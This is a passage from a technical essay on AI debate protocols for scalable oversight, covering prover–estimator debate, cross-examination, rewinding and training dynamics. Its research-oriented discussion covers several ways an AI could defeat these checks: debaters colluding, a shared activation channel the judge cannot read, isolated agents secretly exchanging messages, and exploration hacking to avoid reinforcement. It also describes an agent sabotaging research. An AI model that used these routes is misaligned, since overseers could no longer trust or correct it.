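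These examples also show what was wrong with the 2025 definition, which considered only errors that stay small however the other subclaims turn out. If Bob could make only such errors on the twelve trials, the favourable ones would fail together only by coincidence, and a 1% error on each would make the claim fail in about 0.3% of draws. But Bob can choose to be wrong about several trials at once, as he did when he stayed consistent with his 20%, and the claim then fails in 4% of draws. The corrected definition limits only the *marginal* probability of each subclaim, its overall chance of being true, and lets Bob combine his errors however he likes.

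The old definition required errors to shrink from one level to the next, so ρ was below 1. Under the new definition, ρ is at least 1 for any argument in which the subclaims matter at all. Errors can now grow from each level to the one above, so the rewards must be larger at each lower level to compensate.

### How many debates, and how large an estimator

Suppose again that each claim splits into ten subclaims, over five levels. If Bob can only guess where the flaw is, he finds it in about one of every 100,000 (10^5) ordinary recursive debates. Until he does, training gives Alice no reason to stop lying. With ρ = 4, the corresponding scale for prover–estimator debate is 4^5, or 1,024. For a chain of ten necessary steps at every level, ρ is 10, so the scale is again 100,000 and prover–estimator debate offers no improvement.

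These numbers show how the difficulty grows, but they don't predict how many debates a real training run would need. They leave out noise and constant factors, including the extra factor of ρ from the opening answer. If Alice's rewards typically varied by about 1 from debate to debate, it would take about a million debates to detect a difference of 1/1,024 in her average.

The bound on Bob's size is much less encouraging. It is proportional to

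*q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*² / η²

where *n* is the length of the question. Bob is a circuit that can consult Alice's strategy at every gate. The exponential factor arises because the proof keeps a separate probability for each of the 2^*q* combinations of true and false subclaims. For *q* = 10, the factor 2^30 is about a billion. The margin η must also be small compared with Alice's honest reward. If it is 1% of 1/4,096, dividing by η² multiplies the bound by a further 170 billion.

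Taken literally, this would mean that writing out and checking all 100,000 steps takes far less work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* treats *q* as a constant and claims an advantage for long arguments when ρ is much smaller than *q*. Since η has to shrink along with Alice's reward, the bound grows with the depth like ρ^(2*d*), while the full argument grows like *q*^*d*. The bound therefore falls below the size of the full argument only if ρ² is less than *q*, and then only for long enough arguments. With ρ = 4 and *q* = 10, ρ² is 16, so the bound never falls below the size of the full argument.

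But the bound is for the worst case over everything Alice might try. When she hid one flaw among ten subclaims, Bob didn't need that much effort, because he only had to divide by ten. A trained estimator might likewise find good probabilities from general knowledge, without a separate entry for every combination. It is unknown how close practical cases come to the worst case, and the 2025 version lists finding lower bounds on Bob's size as an open problem.

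Small splits with spare evidence look much better on every measure. If each claim has three lines of evidence and any two are enough, ρ is 1.5 and 2^(3*q*) is only 512. Eleven levels of this would cover 177,147 steps at the bottom, and 1.5^11 is about 86. The difficulty is that every subclaim, at every level, would have to have a spare line of evidence.

### True claims that lose

An honest Alice with a fragile argument can do almost as badly as a liar. Suppose ρ is 4, but her argument has five levels with ten necessary steps at each, all true. A dishonest Bob gives her claim a probability of 0%, so she loses the opening reward of 1/4,096. He then spreads his error over ten subclaims, spreads each share over ten more, and so on. By the time the human judges a single step, Bob is wrong about it by only one part in 100,000. Alice receives 1/100,000, about a twenty-fourth of what she would have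 earned with a stable argument.

Bob behaves the same way when the argument does contain a hidden flaw. The two cases are hard to tell apart from the rewards, so the protocol rejects both. Developers could accept the honest chain by setting ρ to 10, but they would be back to the scale of 100,000 debates. Li and colleagues' impossibility result for fragile arguments implies that a cleverer scoring rule wouldn't help.

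The rejection does give Alice a useful incentive to find a stable way to split up her claim, and she needs only one, even if all the others are fragile. In the software example, Bob may be able to guess roughly where bugs are likely without finding one. Alice then does best by supplying many tests, which together show that the code is probably right even if each proves little. But if neither of them can locate the faults in her code, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she can't reliably show that these are too low.

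But many questions may not have such an argument. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, expects most computations in practice to have at least one unstable point. For example, Alice might have to spell out what a vague question means before presenting several pieces of evidence. If she gets the meaning wrong, the evidence is worthless. AISI notes that the theorems assume everyone, including the estimator, knows which points are unstable, and it calls this assumption "unrealistic for natural language debates".

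The 2025 definition did not allow a vital subclaim that Bob might doubt, but the corrected one does. If the caffeine claim needs both a correct reading of the question and a majority of the twelve trials, ρ rises from 4 to 5, because Bob can add his doubt about the reading to his doubts about the trials. Over five levels, the scale goes from 1,024 to 3,125. The corrected definition can therefore accept a few vital premises, but an argument with many of them soon has the same problem as the chain.

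According to Brown-Cohen and Irving, taking majority votes among independent pieces of evidence can make an argument stable, if every human judgement at the bottom of the argument has enough such evidence. They proved this for the old definition of stability. Somebody also has to know that the evidence is independent, and they leave open whether a judge who sees three pieces could tell. Ten clues about a painting that all come from one letter would look like a reliable majority. The new definition protects Alice against a Bob who doubts all ten at once, but the theorem takes the rule for combining the clues as given, and that rule is wrong if the letter is forged.

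The provability condition can also fail. Alice has to know the answer to any subclaim Bob might get wrong, so she can't win with an argument whose parts she only thinks are likely. Irving explains in the comments on the post that without this condition, nearly every problem would count as having a stable argument. One could rewrite a problem as a polynomial, as in Shamir's single-prover theorem, and its many values would provide plenty of independent evidence for any answer, but Alice usually couldn't work out those values.

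Bob's role is also narrower than in the 2018 debate protocol, because he never makes an argument of his own. If he knows exactly which line of code is wrong, he can lower a probability, but the protocol has no step for telling the human why. The 2025 version of the paper expresses the hope that later protocols will restore argument and counter-argument, among other features.

Finally, the guarantee holds only on average over the training questions. Bob's probabilities have to be indistinguishable from the truth on average, so Alice may be able to exploit him on rare questions. An Alice who is right on 95% of questions meets the theorem's standard for τ = 1%, even if the other 5% are the ones where mistakes do the most harm. Her reward in a single debate is also weak evidence that her answer was right, since a liar who names the wrong subclaim still gains 0.1 nine times out of ten. Prover–estimator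 debate is therefore much more useful for training a model than for checking one important answer. Doubly-efficient debate settles each question separately, but it requires a complete transcript.

### Barnes's criticism

Beth Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments with Christiano in 2020, praised the technical work in a comment on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving. But she didn't think the work should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscation is a problem for recursive oversight, and she called the paper's title "a bit misleading".

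Her reason was that soundness alone is easy, because a judge can always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. It is harder to reject obfuscated arguments while still accepting honest ones that look similar. Barnes sees two possible solutions. Obfuscation might be rare in practice, either because it is hard to construct or because honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument. If it is not rare, the protocol needs to recognise when the debaters would easily have noticed a flaw.

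Debaters who understand the proof behind a primality test would know which lemma to dispute if one were false, but they don't know which interval contains a factor of a large number. Prover–estimator debate doesn't use this distinction, and Barnes wrote that it doesn't solve the examples in the original post.

Irving agreed with her comment and said he and his colleagues hoped to run more experiments with people and build datasets that test for obfuscation. He thought experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Pfau, who works with Irving, asked why the result shouldn't change people's minds. He suspected that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments hadn't realised that such arguments threatened only completeness. Barnes replied that she had always seen it that way.

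Barnes seems right on the narrow question. A protocol that rejected every argument would also be sound, so the value of this one depends on how many honest arguments it accepts, and the theorem doesn't establish how common stable arguments are. Still, the result goes beyond rejecting suspicious arguments, because it gives an exact condition under which an honest prover wins without writing everything out, and nobody has to decide whether a particular argument is obfuscated.

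Barnes also objected that the stability condition excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. This was true of the 2025 definition, which she was referring to. The corrected definition admits such proofs with ρ = *q*, but the protocol then saves nothing, so her objection still mostly holds in practice.

Pfau proposed measuring how often stable arguments exist. In his test, the debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem, but the judge doesn't. They debate whether the proof uses some other theorem. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct. The honest debater then has to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use, much as a research adviser has to argue from experience. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in that case.

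Two other commenters questioned the assumptions about Bob and the judge. One asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that Alice and Bob must be the same model or similar ones, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or context. The theorem meets this requirement by letting Bob consult Alice's strategy. If Alice is a much stronger model, Irving expects her to find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

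The other, Charlie Steiner, asked about judges with a systematic bias, such as rating every cheerful claim as probable. Alice could split a false claim into cheerful subclaims, and Bob would lose either way. If he predicts the judge's answers, his probabilities for the subclaims contradict his low probability for the claim. If he stays consistent, the judge contradicts him at the end. Irving replied that such a bias can make the full procedure unsafe even before a debate is used to shorten it, and that fixing this is a separate problem on which he wanted to see more work.

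### Tests with language models

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), presented at an AAAI symposium, appears to be the only published test of the protocol with trained models. It came out a month before the corrected theorem. Guan and Hou used a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, as both prover and estimator, and had it debate reading-comprehension questions about long passages. A stronger model, either GPT-5 mini or Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human and judged the final subclaims by majority vote over several checks.

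They trained the estimator after every batch of debates to match the stronger model's verdicts, and trained the prover with reinforcement learning after every fifth batch. Neither clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover also changed very little from its starting model. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to train for 120 iterations.

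A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model suggests why. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. The estimator put nearly every probability close to 50%, even though it could read the passage.

Guan and Hou's evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that there is a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and that the failure isn't merely one of scale. The limitations they list include small models, little computing power, shallow debates and no direct training for sensible subclaims. The prover also hardly changed, so it can't have learned much of a strategy, although they write in their abstract that the models settled on strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses.

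We also learn little about obfuscation from the experiment, because Guan and Hou included no arguments with hidden flaws. Their estimator learned from correct labels on the subclaims, which a developer wouldn't have for questions humans can't answer. They did show that the protocol needs models that can already split a claim coherently and estimate probabilities somewhat better than chance. They recommend establishing both abilities before training the two roles together, and only then testing deep debates with planted flaws.

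Other recent experiments use simpler games without probabilities or subclaims. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, ran one of these experiments in 2026 and says that next it particularly wants to study protocols that reward recursive splitting.

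## What an overseer can do with a model that a verifier cannot do with a prover

Prover–estimator debate, like every other debate protocol, protects the judge with a second model that works against the first. A classical verifier needs this kind of protection because it sees only the prover's messages. An AI developer, however, controls the machines the model runs on, and can read the model's activations, copy it, save its state and restart it from an earlier point. These powers can make a second model more useful, and for some questions they can replace it.

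### When neither debater tells the truth

Suppose Alice leaves an inconvenient trial out of the caffeine meta-analysis. Bob notices, but he disputes a different step, which is correct. A rater checks that step and finds nothing wrong, so the judge accepts a false conclusion. Everyone followed the rules, but soundness doesn't protect against this because it assumes Bob is honest.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues relied on the zero-sum reward to prevent this. Bob wins exactly when Alice loses, so he has a reason to speak up. They also considered rewarding both debaters when both are acting honestly, but they thought this would make things worse. Nobody has a definition of honesty to check the debaters against, so the two could agree on statements that fit together and are all false. If a win is worth 1, the rewards look like this:

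| Reward rule | Both keep up Alice's lie | Bob exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | Alice 1, Bob 0 | Alice 0, Bob 1 |
| Both rewarded for seeming honest | Alice 1, Bob 1 | Alice 0, Bob 1 |

Under the second rule, Bob gains nothing by exposing the lie.

Irving and colleagues point out that optimal play stays the same even if debaters remember earlier debates. Alice could offer to lose the next debate if Bob keeps quiet in this one, but Bob does better by exposing her in this debate and then playing the next one well.

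This argument covers only the reward the developer assigns. Suppose Alice and Bob are copies of a model that wants people to accept a certain false answer and values this as much as three wins. Bob then gets the value of one win for exposing the lie and three for keeping quiet. A model that hacks the software so that both copies always win also removes the conflict between them.

The debaters also have to be about equally capable, since a much stronger debater could tell lies that the other can't refute. Self-play makes them equal by using the same network for both, but the order of moves can still give one side an advantage. In the MNIST debates with six pixels and a liar committed to one digit, the honest debater won 90.4% of the time when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first. Irving and colleagues suggest having both debaters speak at once, or running two debates with the order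 reversed.

A zero-sum reward can encourage a debater who is behind to lie. If only winning counts, an honest argument that is sure to lose narrowly has a lower expected reward than a wild claim with a 30% chance of success. Irving and colleagues suggest letting the judge award a score between −1 and 1 instead. Suppose the honest argument would score −0.2, and the wild claim would score 0.2 if it works and −1 if it doesn't. The wild claim then averages −0.64, so the debater does better with the honest argument. But the judge now has to rate how well each side did, which is harder than naming a winner.

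### Giving each debater the other's activations

Irving and colleagues propose giving each debater in a debate the activations that the other's network produced at earlier turns. Unlike chess players, who see the same board but not each other's thoughts, the two debaters then become "one agent competing against itself".

Using the same network for Alice and Bob doesn't by itself ensure that Bob computes what Alice does, because each copy may focus on its own side of the argument. With shared activations, Bob can build on whatever Alice has already computed. If she has computed that a step is false, he has a good chance of detecting it.

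During training, the developer has to treat the shared activations as fixed inputs. Otherwise, the training algorithm could adjust Alice's activations to change what Bob does, when they should serve only her own reasoning.

Shared activations are most useful against deliberate lies. They don't help with an obfuscated argument whose flaw Alice can't locate either. They also give the debaters a channel that the judge can't read, which they could use to collude. So sharing activations strengthens a debate between real opponents, but we still have to assume that the debaters are opponents.

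### Questioning a copy

Cross-examination instead depends on keeping copies of a model apart. Suppose Alice claims that there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She says that three of her primes are between 0 and 5 and two are between 5 and 10. If Bob disputes the first count, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he disputes the second, she lists 5 and 7. She has counted 5 twice, but each list is defensible by itself, and the judge sees only one of them.

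Bob can expose this by questioning a copy of Alice restored from the moment after she made both claims. He asks it which range 5 belongs to. The copy has no information about which claim he will dispute, so it can't tailor its answer to the dispute. If it says the first range, Bob disputes the second claim, which now has only 7 to support it. If Alice then includes 5 in the second range, Bob shows the judge the contradiction.

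Researchers can't reset a person to an earlier point in a debate, so experiments with human debaters have to approximate this, for example with a teammate who hasn't seen the later rounds.

An honest debater may also contradict itself if two copies of it read an obscure question differently. The judge therefore has to decide whether a contradiction matters, and a dishonest Bob has a reason to look for obscure questions.

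Copying a model also lets a developer reward each statement separately. Irving and colleagues describe a version of debate in which a new pair of debaters speaks at every turn, so the debater at turn seven has no reason to defend a lie that an earlier copy told at turn two. But the judge then has to decide who did better at each turn, which may be much harder than judging the whole debate.

In Irving's protocol for errors in unknown places, a snapshot of Bob can also supply the rule for when Bob should overrule the human judge. The developer takes this snapshot, which Irving's post for UK AISI calls Cliff, after Bob has seen the main question. When a question is about to reach the human, the developer asks Cliff whether to reject the human's answer, then resets him. Cliff's decision on one question therefore can't depend on what else came up in the debate. The developer can also check that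 Cliff doesn't reject too often by asking him thousands of sample questions, which takes no human time.

The difficulty is that Cliff has to be ready for questions that the debate hasn't reached yet. Building up his rule during the debate might help, but different branches of the argument can lead to the same question, and Irving wasn't sure how to handle this.

### Results that survive some wrong answers

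Chen and colleagues look for protocols that need only one prover. As the example of the thousand yes-or-no questions showed, no such protocol can be efficient for every computation that consults an oracle. They therefore consider computations that tolerate some wrong answers.

A computation is *ε-robust* on a given input if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Because an early wrong answer can change which questions come up later, the definition compares each answer with what the judge would say to the question actually asked.

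In the earlier example, where 66 of 99 papers support a claim, changing 16 answers still leaves a majority, so the result is robust for ε of about 16%.

Now suppose Alice writes down an answer to every query, and her answers lead to a false result. More than a fraction ε of them must be wrong, because fewer wrong answers couldn't have changed the result. If the judge checks *t* answers at random, the probability of missing every wrong one is at most

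(1 − ε)^*t* ≤ e^(−ε*t*)

With *t* = 3/ε, the probability is about 5%. For ε = 1%, that means 300 checks, whether the computation involves ten thousand questions or ten billion. With 1,375 checks, the probability falls below one in a million.

Because the question is chosen at random, no debater can steer the judge towards one that people get wrong. If the result is robust to a few wrong answers, the protocol can also tolerate some of the judge's own errors. Suppose the result stays correct when up to 2% of the answers are wrong, and people are wrong about at most 1% of the questions on Alice's list. To reach a false result, Alice has to answer more than 2% of the questions wrongly, so people would reject her answers on more than 1% of the list.

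### Making the prover stick to her answers

Random checks are not enough, because the judge also has to know that Alice's answers lead to the result she claims. Verifying this could take a huge amount of calculation, but once every query has a written answer, the calculation requires no further oracle calls. The algebraic proofs that fail for human judgement therefore work for this part, and a computer can check them.

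Alice also has to commit to her answers before she knows which ones the judge will check. Otherwise, she could answer every sampled question truthfully and still claim a false result.

One of Chen and colleagues' protocols uses cryptography for this. Alice first sends a hash of her list, which is a short fingerprint of it. When the judge picks an entry, she reveals it with a proof that it belongs to the list with that fingerprint. The protocol is secure as long as she can't find two lists with the same fingerprint, which assumes a limit on what the model can compute. But scalable oversight is for models that may be more capable than their overseers. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* adds that AI-discovered results, still under review, may weaken some common cryptographic assumptions.

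Chen and colleagues also have a protocol without cryptography, but it needs more human answers when later questions depend on earlier answers. For example, the answers about a trial's design might determine what the judge is asked about its data. The judge then has to check that the question about the data was the right one. Even if the final result is robust to errors, the choice of question may not be, so Alice could switch between several lists of answers that are each nearly correct. To prevent this, she sends a checksum of each round of answers at the start. With *d* rounds of questions, the protocol needs about *d*/ε human answers.

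The rewinding protocol uses the developer's control over the model instead:

1. Alice works through the whole computation and prepares a long encoded record of it, but she doesn't send it.
2. The developer saves a snapshot of her state.
3. Each time the judge needs an entry from the record, the developer restores the snapshot and asks for that entry alone.
4. A computer uses some of these entries to check that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result.
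5. The judge picks about 1/ε of the queries at random and checks the recorded answers to them.

The real protocol prepares several records in turn and takes a snapshot for each. Every reply depends only on the snapshot and the question just asked. So even if Alice has no honest record, the snapshot fixes her reply about each entry, and the judge is in effect reading from a table that Alice can no longer change. This works even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

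A classical verifier can get an effect similar to rewinding by using two provers who can't communicate, much as police question suspects separately. But converting a rewinding protocol into a two-prover one weakens its guarantee. If the verifier asks 100 questions and a false claim succeeds one time in three, the converted protocol is only guaranteed to keep that success rate below 99.3%, so the verifier would have to repeat it many times.

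| Protocol | Human answers needed | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | 1 | An honest debater who disputes a false step |
| Chen and colleagues, without cryptography | About *d*/ε | A robust result |
| Chen and colleagues, with cryptography | About 1/ε | A robust result and a prover who can't break the hash function |
| Rewinding | About 1/ε | A robust result and a prover with no memory across resets |

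Chen and colleagues can also manage with one query and no robustness if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, which rules out human judgement.

### An experiment with up to 67 million queries

The rewinding protocol's designers tested it in October 2026 on a task based on the MNIST debates. The oracle was a neural network like the judge in those debates. It took six pixels and a digit as input and output whether the pixels looked like that digit. The computation ran this check on many random sets of pixels from one image and took the majority answer.

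As the number of queries varied from 256 to 2^26 (about 67 million), the median ε stayed between 0.30 and 0.32. The judge needed a median of about 76 queries at every size, and the chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion. At the largest size, direct evaluation took about 840,000 times as many queries as the judge made.

The savings in computing time were smaller. At the largest size, the judge's checks took 1.9 milliseconds and direct evaluation took 16 milliseconds. The checks were slower than direct evaluation below about seven million queries. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation at the larger sizes. But these times came from looking up the network's answers in a table. If each answer came from a person, the number of queries would matter far more.

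*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* acknowledges that this computation didn't need a prover. A judge can estimate a majority by sampling the answers directly. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 76 random answers and a margin of 0.31, the sample majority would be wrong less than once in two million trials. The protocol becomes useful when the computation does more with the answers than count them, or when earlier answers determine later questions. The researchers selected 50 images whose results were robust with 256 queries, so the experiment doesn't show how common robustness is. The prover was an ordinary program, not a trained model.

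Human answers would cause another problem, because the judge rejects Alice's claim after a single mismatch. If an honest Alice predicts raters correctly 99% of the time, all 76 of her sampled answers would match only about 47% of the time. The judge would have to allow some mismatches, which is easy when ε is 30%. If ε is 1%, the judge would need many more samples to tell an honest Alice from a dishonest one.

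### Which questions are robust?

Chen and colleagues think it is natural to assume robustness when the oracle is a person. People make mistakes, so a result that changes with a few of their answers doesn't mean much. For tasks that aren't already robust, Chen and colleagues suggest the same rephrasing and majority votes that reduce random errors.

But the paper's first example of scalable oversight is a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. If 100 of 1,000 clauses are bad, 30 random checks will find at least one of them about 96% of the time. If only one is bad, they will find it 3% of the time. A result that depends on one clause can still be important. Robert Moses needed only a few phrases, and a backdoor may need only one line of code.

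Asking more people doesn't help much either, because extra raters remove random errors but the conclusion still depends on every step. If a conclusion needs 1,000 correct steps and many raters judge each one, a dishonest prover can reverse the conclusion by changing just over half of the answers about a single step, which is about one answer in 2,000. A 95% chance of catching this takes about 6,000 sampled answers, six times as many as asking about every step once.

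Several independent lines of evidence work better. In the earlier example with eleven levels, each claim had three lines of evidence and any two were enough. If all 177,147 answers at the bottom agree, a dishonest prover must change at least 2,048 of them, or about 1.2%, to reverse the conclusion, so the judge needs about 260 random checks. But Alice must work out all 177,147 answers, whereas in prover–estimator debate she follows only one path through them.

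A developer may also not know whether a result is robust. In the MNIST experiment, the researchers could calculate ε exactly because they had every answer. Real oversight is meant to avoid collecting every answer, so the developer would have to argue for robustness from the structure of the task. Finding no errors in a sample doesn't show that the result is robust.

### Memory outside the snapshot

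Rewinding also requires that a reset erase everything the model has learned since the snapshot, so the guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere the reset doesn't erase. For example, a copy that can write to a file could record what the judge asked, and the next copy could adjust its answers to fit. If the model uses random numbers, the snapshot has to fix those too.

Keeping copies apart may be hard in practice. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages.

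The model doesn't need all its tools while the judge is questioning it, so a developer could let it search the web and run programs first, then disconnect it before taking the snapshot. It would still need its own records, which may be too long to fit in its context, so the developer would have to make them read-only or restore them along with the model. The protocol restores the model before every question, and the theory doesn't count the work this takes, but each restore of a large model means copying a lot of data.

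## From best play to models produced by training

Theorems about debate describe what happens when both sides play well, but a developer doesn't get to choose how the models play. The developer chooses a reward and a training method and gets whatever models come out. To conclude that these models are honest, one needs four separate claims:

1. **Existence:** there is a strategy that answers correctly and that a model of realistic size could carry out.
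2. **Equilibrium:** whenever neither player can gain much by changing strategy, the answers are correct.
3. **Learning:** training reaches such an equilibrium.
4. **Generalisation:** the trained model plays the same way on questions it didn't meet in training.

Debate theorems can prove that strategies with the desired properties exist and form an equilibrium, but it is easy to assume without noticing that training will find those strategies and that they will generalise. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, for example, concludes that one can train debaters with "standard methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria". The conclusion holds for any method that does converge to such an equilibrium, but nobody has shown that the usual methods of training language models do.

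The equilibrium claim also has to cover every equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, all equilibria give a player the same payoff, but the player may behave differently in each. If Alice gets the same reward for lying as for telling the truth, training on that reward gives her no incentive to tell the truth. A useful theorem therefore has to show that wrong answers lower her reward, as the one for prover–estimator debate does.

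### An estimator that exists but that nobody can build

The soundness proof for prover–estimator debate shows that a suitable strategy exists for Bob, the estimator, but not that training would find it. No developer could carry out the proof's procedure for constructing this strategy, because every correction to Bob's probabilities requires the true answers, even to subclaims that neither debater can settle. For ten subclaims and a smallest detectable difference of 1%, the procedure could make about 92 million corrections.

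The finished Bob would be limited in size, but small things can be very hard to find. For example, nobody knows the prime factors of RSA-2048, though each has about 309 digits and would fit on a few lines of paper.

Training might still produce a good Bob if he learns from human verdicts on the last subclaim of each debate and from losing to Alice. But the theorem doesn't cover this kind of learning. It also constructs Bob for a fixed Alice, whereas in training she usually changes while he is learning to answer her.

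### Play that circles the equilibrium

Two players can each keep improving against the other without ever reaching an equilibrium. For example, one player chooses a number *x* to make *f*(*x*, *y*) = *xy* small, while the other chooses *y* to make it large. The equilibrium is *x* = *y* = 0, where neither can gain by moving alone.

For a debate, let *x* be how much more often Alice lies than she would at equilibrium, and let *y* be how much more Bob checks than he would at equilibrium. Checking uses up some of Bob's resources, such as part of his word limit. When Bob checks a lot, Alice does better to lie less. Once she rarely lies, Bob gains too little from checking to justify the resources it uses, so he checks less, and Alice then does better to lie more.

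Suppose both players adjust at the same time, each following its own gradient with a step of size η. The new values are

*x*′ = *x* − η*y* and *y*′ = *y* + η*x*

The squared distance from the equilibrium becomes

(*x* − η*y*)² + (*y* + η*x*)² = (1 + η²)(*x*² + *y*²)

because the terms in *xy* cancel. So every step takes the players further from the equilibrium, in an outward spiral. If they start at distance 1 with η = 0.1, they are at distance 1.6 after 100 steps and about 145 after 1,000. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. (Real rates of lying can't go below 0% or above 100%, so the players would end up swinging between extremes.)

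Changing the algorithm can fix this. Each player can first compute where both would be after an ordinary step, then move using the gradient at that point. The squared distance is then multiplied by 1 − η² + η⁴ at each step, which is below 1 whenever η is between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1, the distance after 1,000 steps is about 0.007.

Another fix is to keep the ordinary steps and average all the positions, so that points on opposite sides of the circle cancel. With η = 0.01 and 10,000 steps, the players finish 1.65 from the equilibrium, but their average position is within 0.03 of it. Averaging works only if the steps are small enough for the length of the run. The good strategy is also a mixture of everything the model did during training, so a developer who deploys only the final version gets a single point on the circle instead of the average.

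Language models have billions of parameters and play a much more complicated game, in which training may or may not cycle. But the example shows that steady improvement by both sides isn't evidence that they are approaching best play.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues raised a related concern, that honest debaters might forget how to refute lies. If Alice stops lying, training no longer rewards Bob for being able to catch her, and he may lose the ability. Alice would then win if she lied again. Having Bob also debate older, less honest versions of Alice, a rough form of averaging, should help.

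*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* includes a test for cycling. Researchers at Google DeepMind saved versions of Alice and Bob throughout training and played each against opponents saved within 5% of the run before or after it. Bob seemed to stop improving about 25% of the way through, and Alice about 40%. There was no clear cycling. However, such close comparisons could miss a slow cycle, and they don't show whether a late Bob can still refute the lies of a much earlier Alice.

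### Games with more moves than anyone can list

Averaging comes with general guarantees, but the standard methods keep a score for every possible move, which is infeasible when a move is a paragraph of text. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examines which guarantees still hold in games this large.

They measure learning by *regret*, which is how much more a player would have earned by repeating the single best move in every round. If both players' regret per round falls towards zero in a zero-sum game, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

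Since the players can't list the moves, the theory assumes they have an oracle that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. Even with this oracle, the regret of any efficient method can be as large as about √*N*, where *N* is the number of possible moves. But if the oracle adds random noise to the moves' past scores before picking the best, the regret over *T* games is at most about √(*T* ln *N*).

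A list of a thousand words allows *N* = 10⁶⁰ statements of twenty words. √*N* is then 10³⁰, so the guarantee without noise gives no useful bound for any feasible number of debates. But ln *N* is only about 138, so with noise the average regret falls below 0.01 after about 1.4 million debates, ignoring constant factors.

The paper's own algorithm limits a second kind of regret, which is what a player would have gained by replacing one particular move with another every time they used it. Limiting it matters mainly in games that aren't zero-sum, so the simpler guarantee is enough for debate.

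The theory counts each call to the oracle as one step, but for a language model, finding the best of 10⁶⁰ replies would take a whole training run, which might not succeed. The result therefore weakens the assumption about training, which no longer has to find an equilibrium directly but still has to find very good replies to a fixed record of past play.

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* also reports a small experiment that involved no training. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 reading-comprehension questions, in debates of up to five rounds. The researchers added noise to the scores that the debaters saw between rounds, made the debaters' wording more random, or did both. The judge was right more often with both kinds of noise than with neither (*p* = 0.045, one-tailed). This is weak evidence because it comes from the best of three variants. The noise also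 acted within single debates, while the theory is about learning over many debates.

### Almost playing well

Even successful training stops short of best play, and small mistakes can add up. To catch a false count of the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, Bob has to pick a false half of the range a hundred times in a row. If he picks correctly 99% of the time and Alice always leaves only one false half, he wins 37% of debates. To win 95% of them, he has to pick correctly 99.95% of the time.

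In prover–estimator debate, Bob doesn't have to find the false subclaim, but the equilibrium theorem holds only if the players' rewards fall short of what best play would earn by at most a tiny amount. A developer would struggle to measure such a shortfall, let alone train until it disappears.

Rare rewards also make learning slow. Many training methods have a model try the same question several times and reinforce the attempts that did better than average. Suppose Bob finds Alice's flaw in one attempt out of 1,024. Then fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts contain a success, and he learns nothing from the other groups because all eight attempts fail. Even if honesty is the best strategy in such a game, training may end before there have been enough successes for the models to learn it.

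### Strategies that a model never tries

Training can reinforce only what a model does. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* discusses *exploration hacking*, where a model avoids strategies that would earn a high reward so that training doesn't reinforce them. For example, Bob might know a counterargument that would expose a falsehood he wants people to believe, and avoid using it. If he has a one-in-a-billion chance of using it in each debate, there is only a 0.1% chance that he uses it even once in a million debates.

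From the outside, this looks like success. The rewards level off, just as they would if Bob had reached best play. The safety case therefore requires an *exploration guarantee*, which is evidence that the models aren't passing up much reward. Nobody knows how to get a robust one, but the sketch lists some early ideas:

- Train another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
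- Let a trusted model make many attempts and keep the best, which shows how much the untrusted model should at least be able to find.
- Keep Alice fixed and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back.
- Use the model's internals to predict whether it stopped improving because it reached an equilibrium or because it failed to explore.

Training Bob further against a fixed Alice seems the easiest to try, but it works only if Bob explores. If he is a copy of the same model and also holds back, her reward won't fall, so he would have to be a model that doesn't share her aims.

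The sketch favors this approach because it doesn't require a definition of "scheming". A developer only has to show that the model is pursuing its reward. But that helps only if the reward is good. If the judge makes systematic errors, a model that explores more fully will find more of them.

In one experiment, Google DeepMind instructed Alice to give wrong answers but rewarded her during training for convincing the judge. Her accuracy started much lower than an ordinary Alice's but rose to about the same peak, and by then she was ignoring the instruction. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* calls this a relatively mild test. Alice presumably still gave some right answers at the start, which training could reinforce. A model that never gave any might not have recovered.

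The other experiment followed up on Bob's reward levelling off early. The researchers kept Alice's solutions fixed and trained Bob using the answer key. He learned to judge solutions well when he was rewarded for saying correctly whether they were right, but improved only slowly when he was rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. So he had stopped improving in the debates well before he reached the limit of what he could detect. Nothing suggests that he was holding back on purpose, and the researchers suspect that the judge was noisy or stubborn. Still, a flat reward curve is poor evidence that a model has run out of better strategies.

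### The safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes an AI company that uses an agent for its own AI research. The developers send questions to an offline datacentre, where the agent works for perhaps 12 hours and does one or two weeks of human labour. It returns something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. The main risk is that the agent sabotages the research.

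The argument has four claims, in this order:

| Claim | What a theorem can support | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
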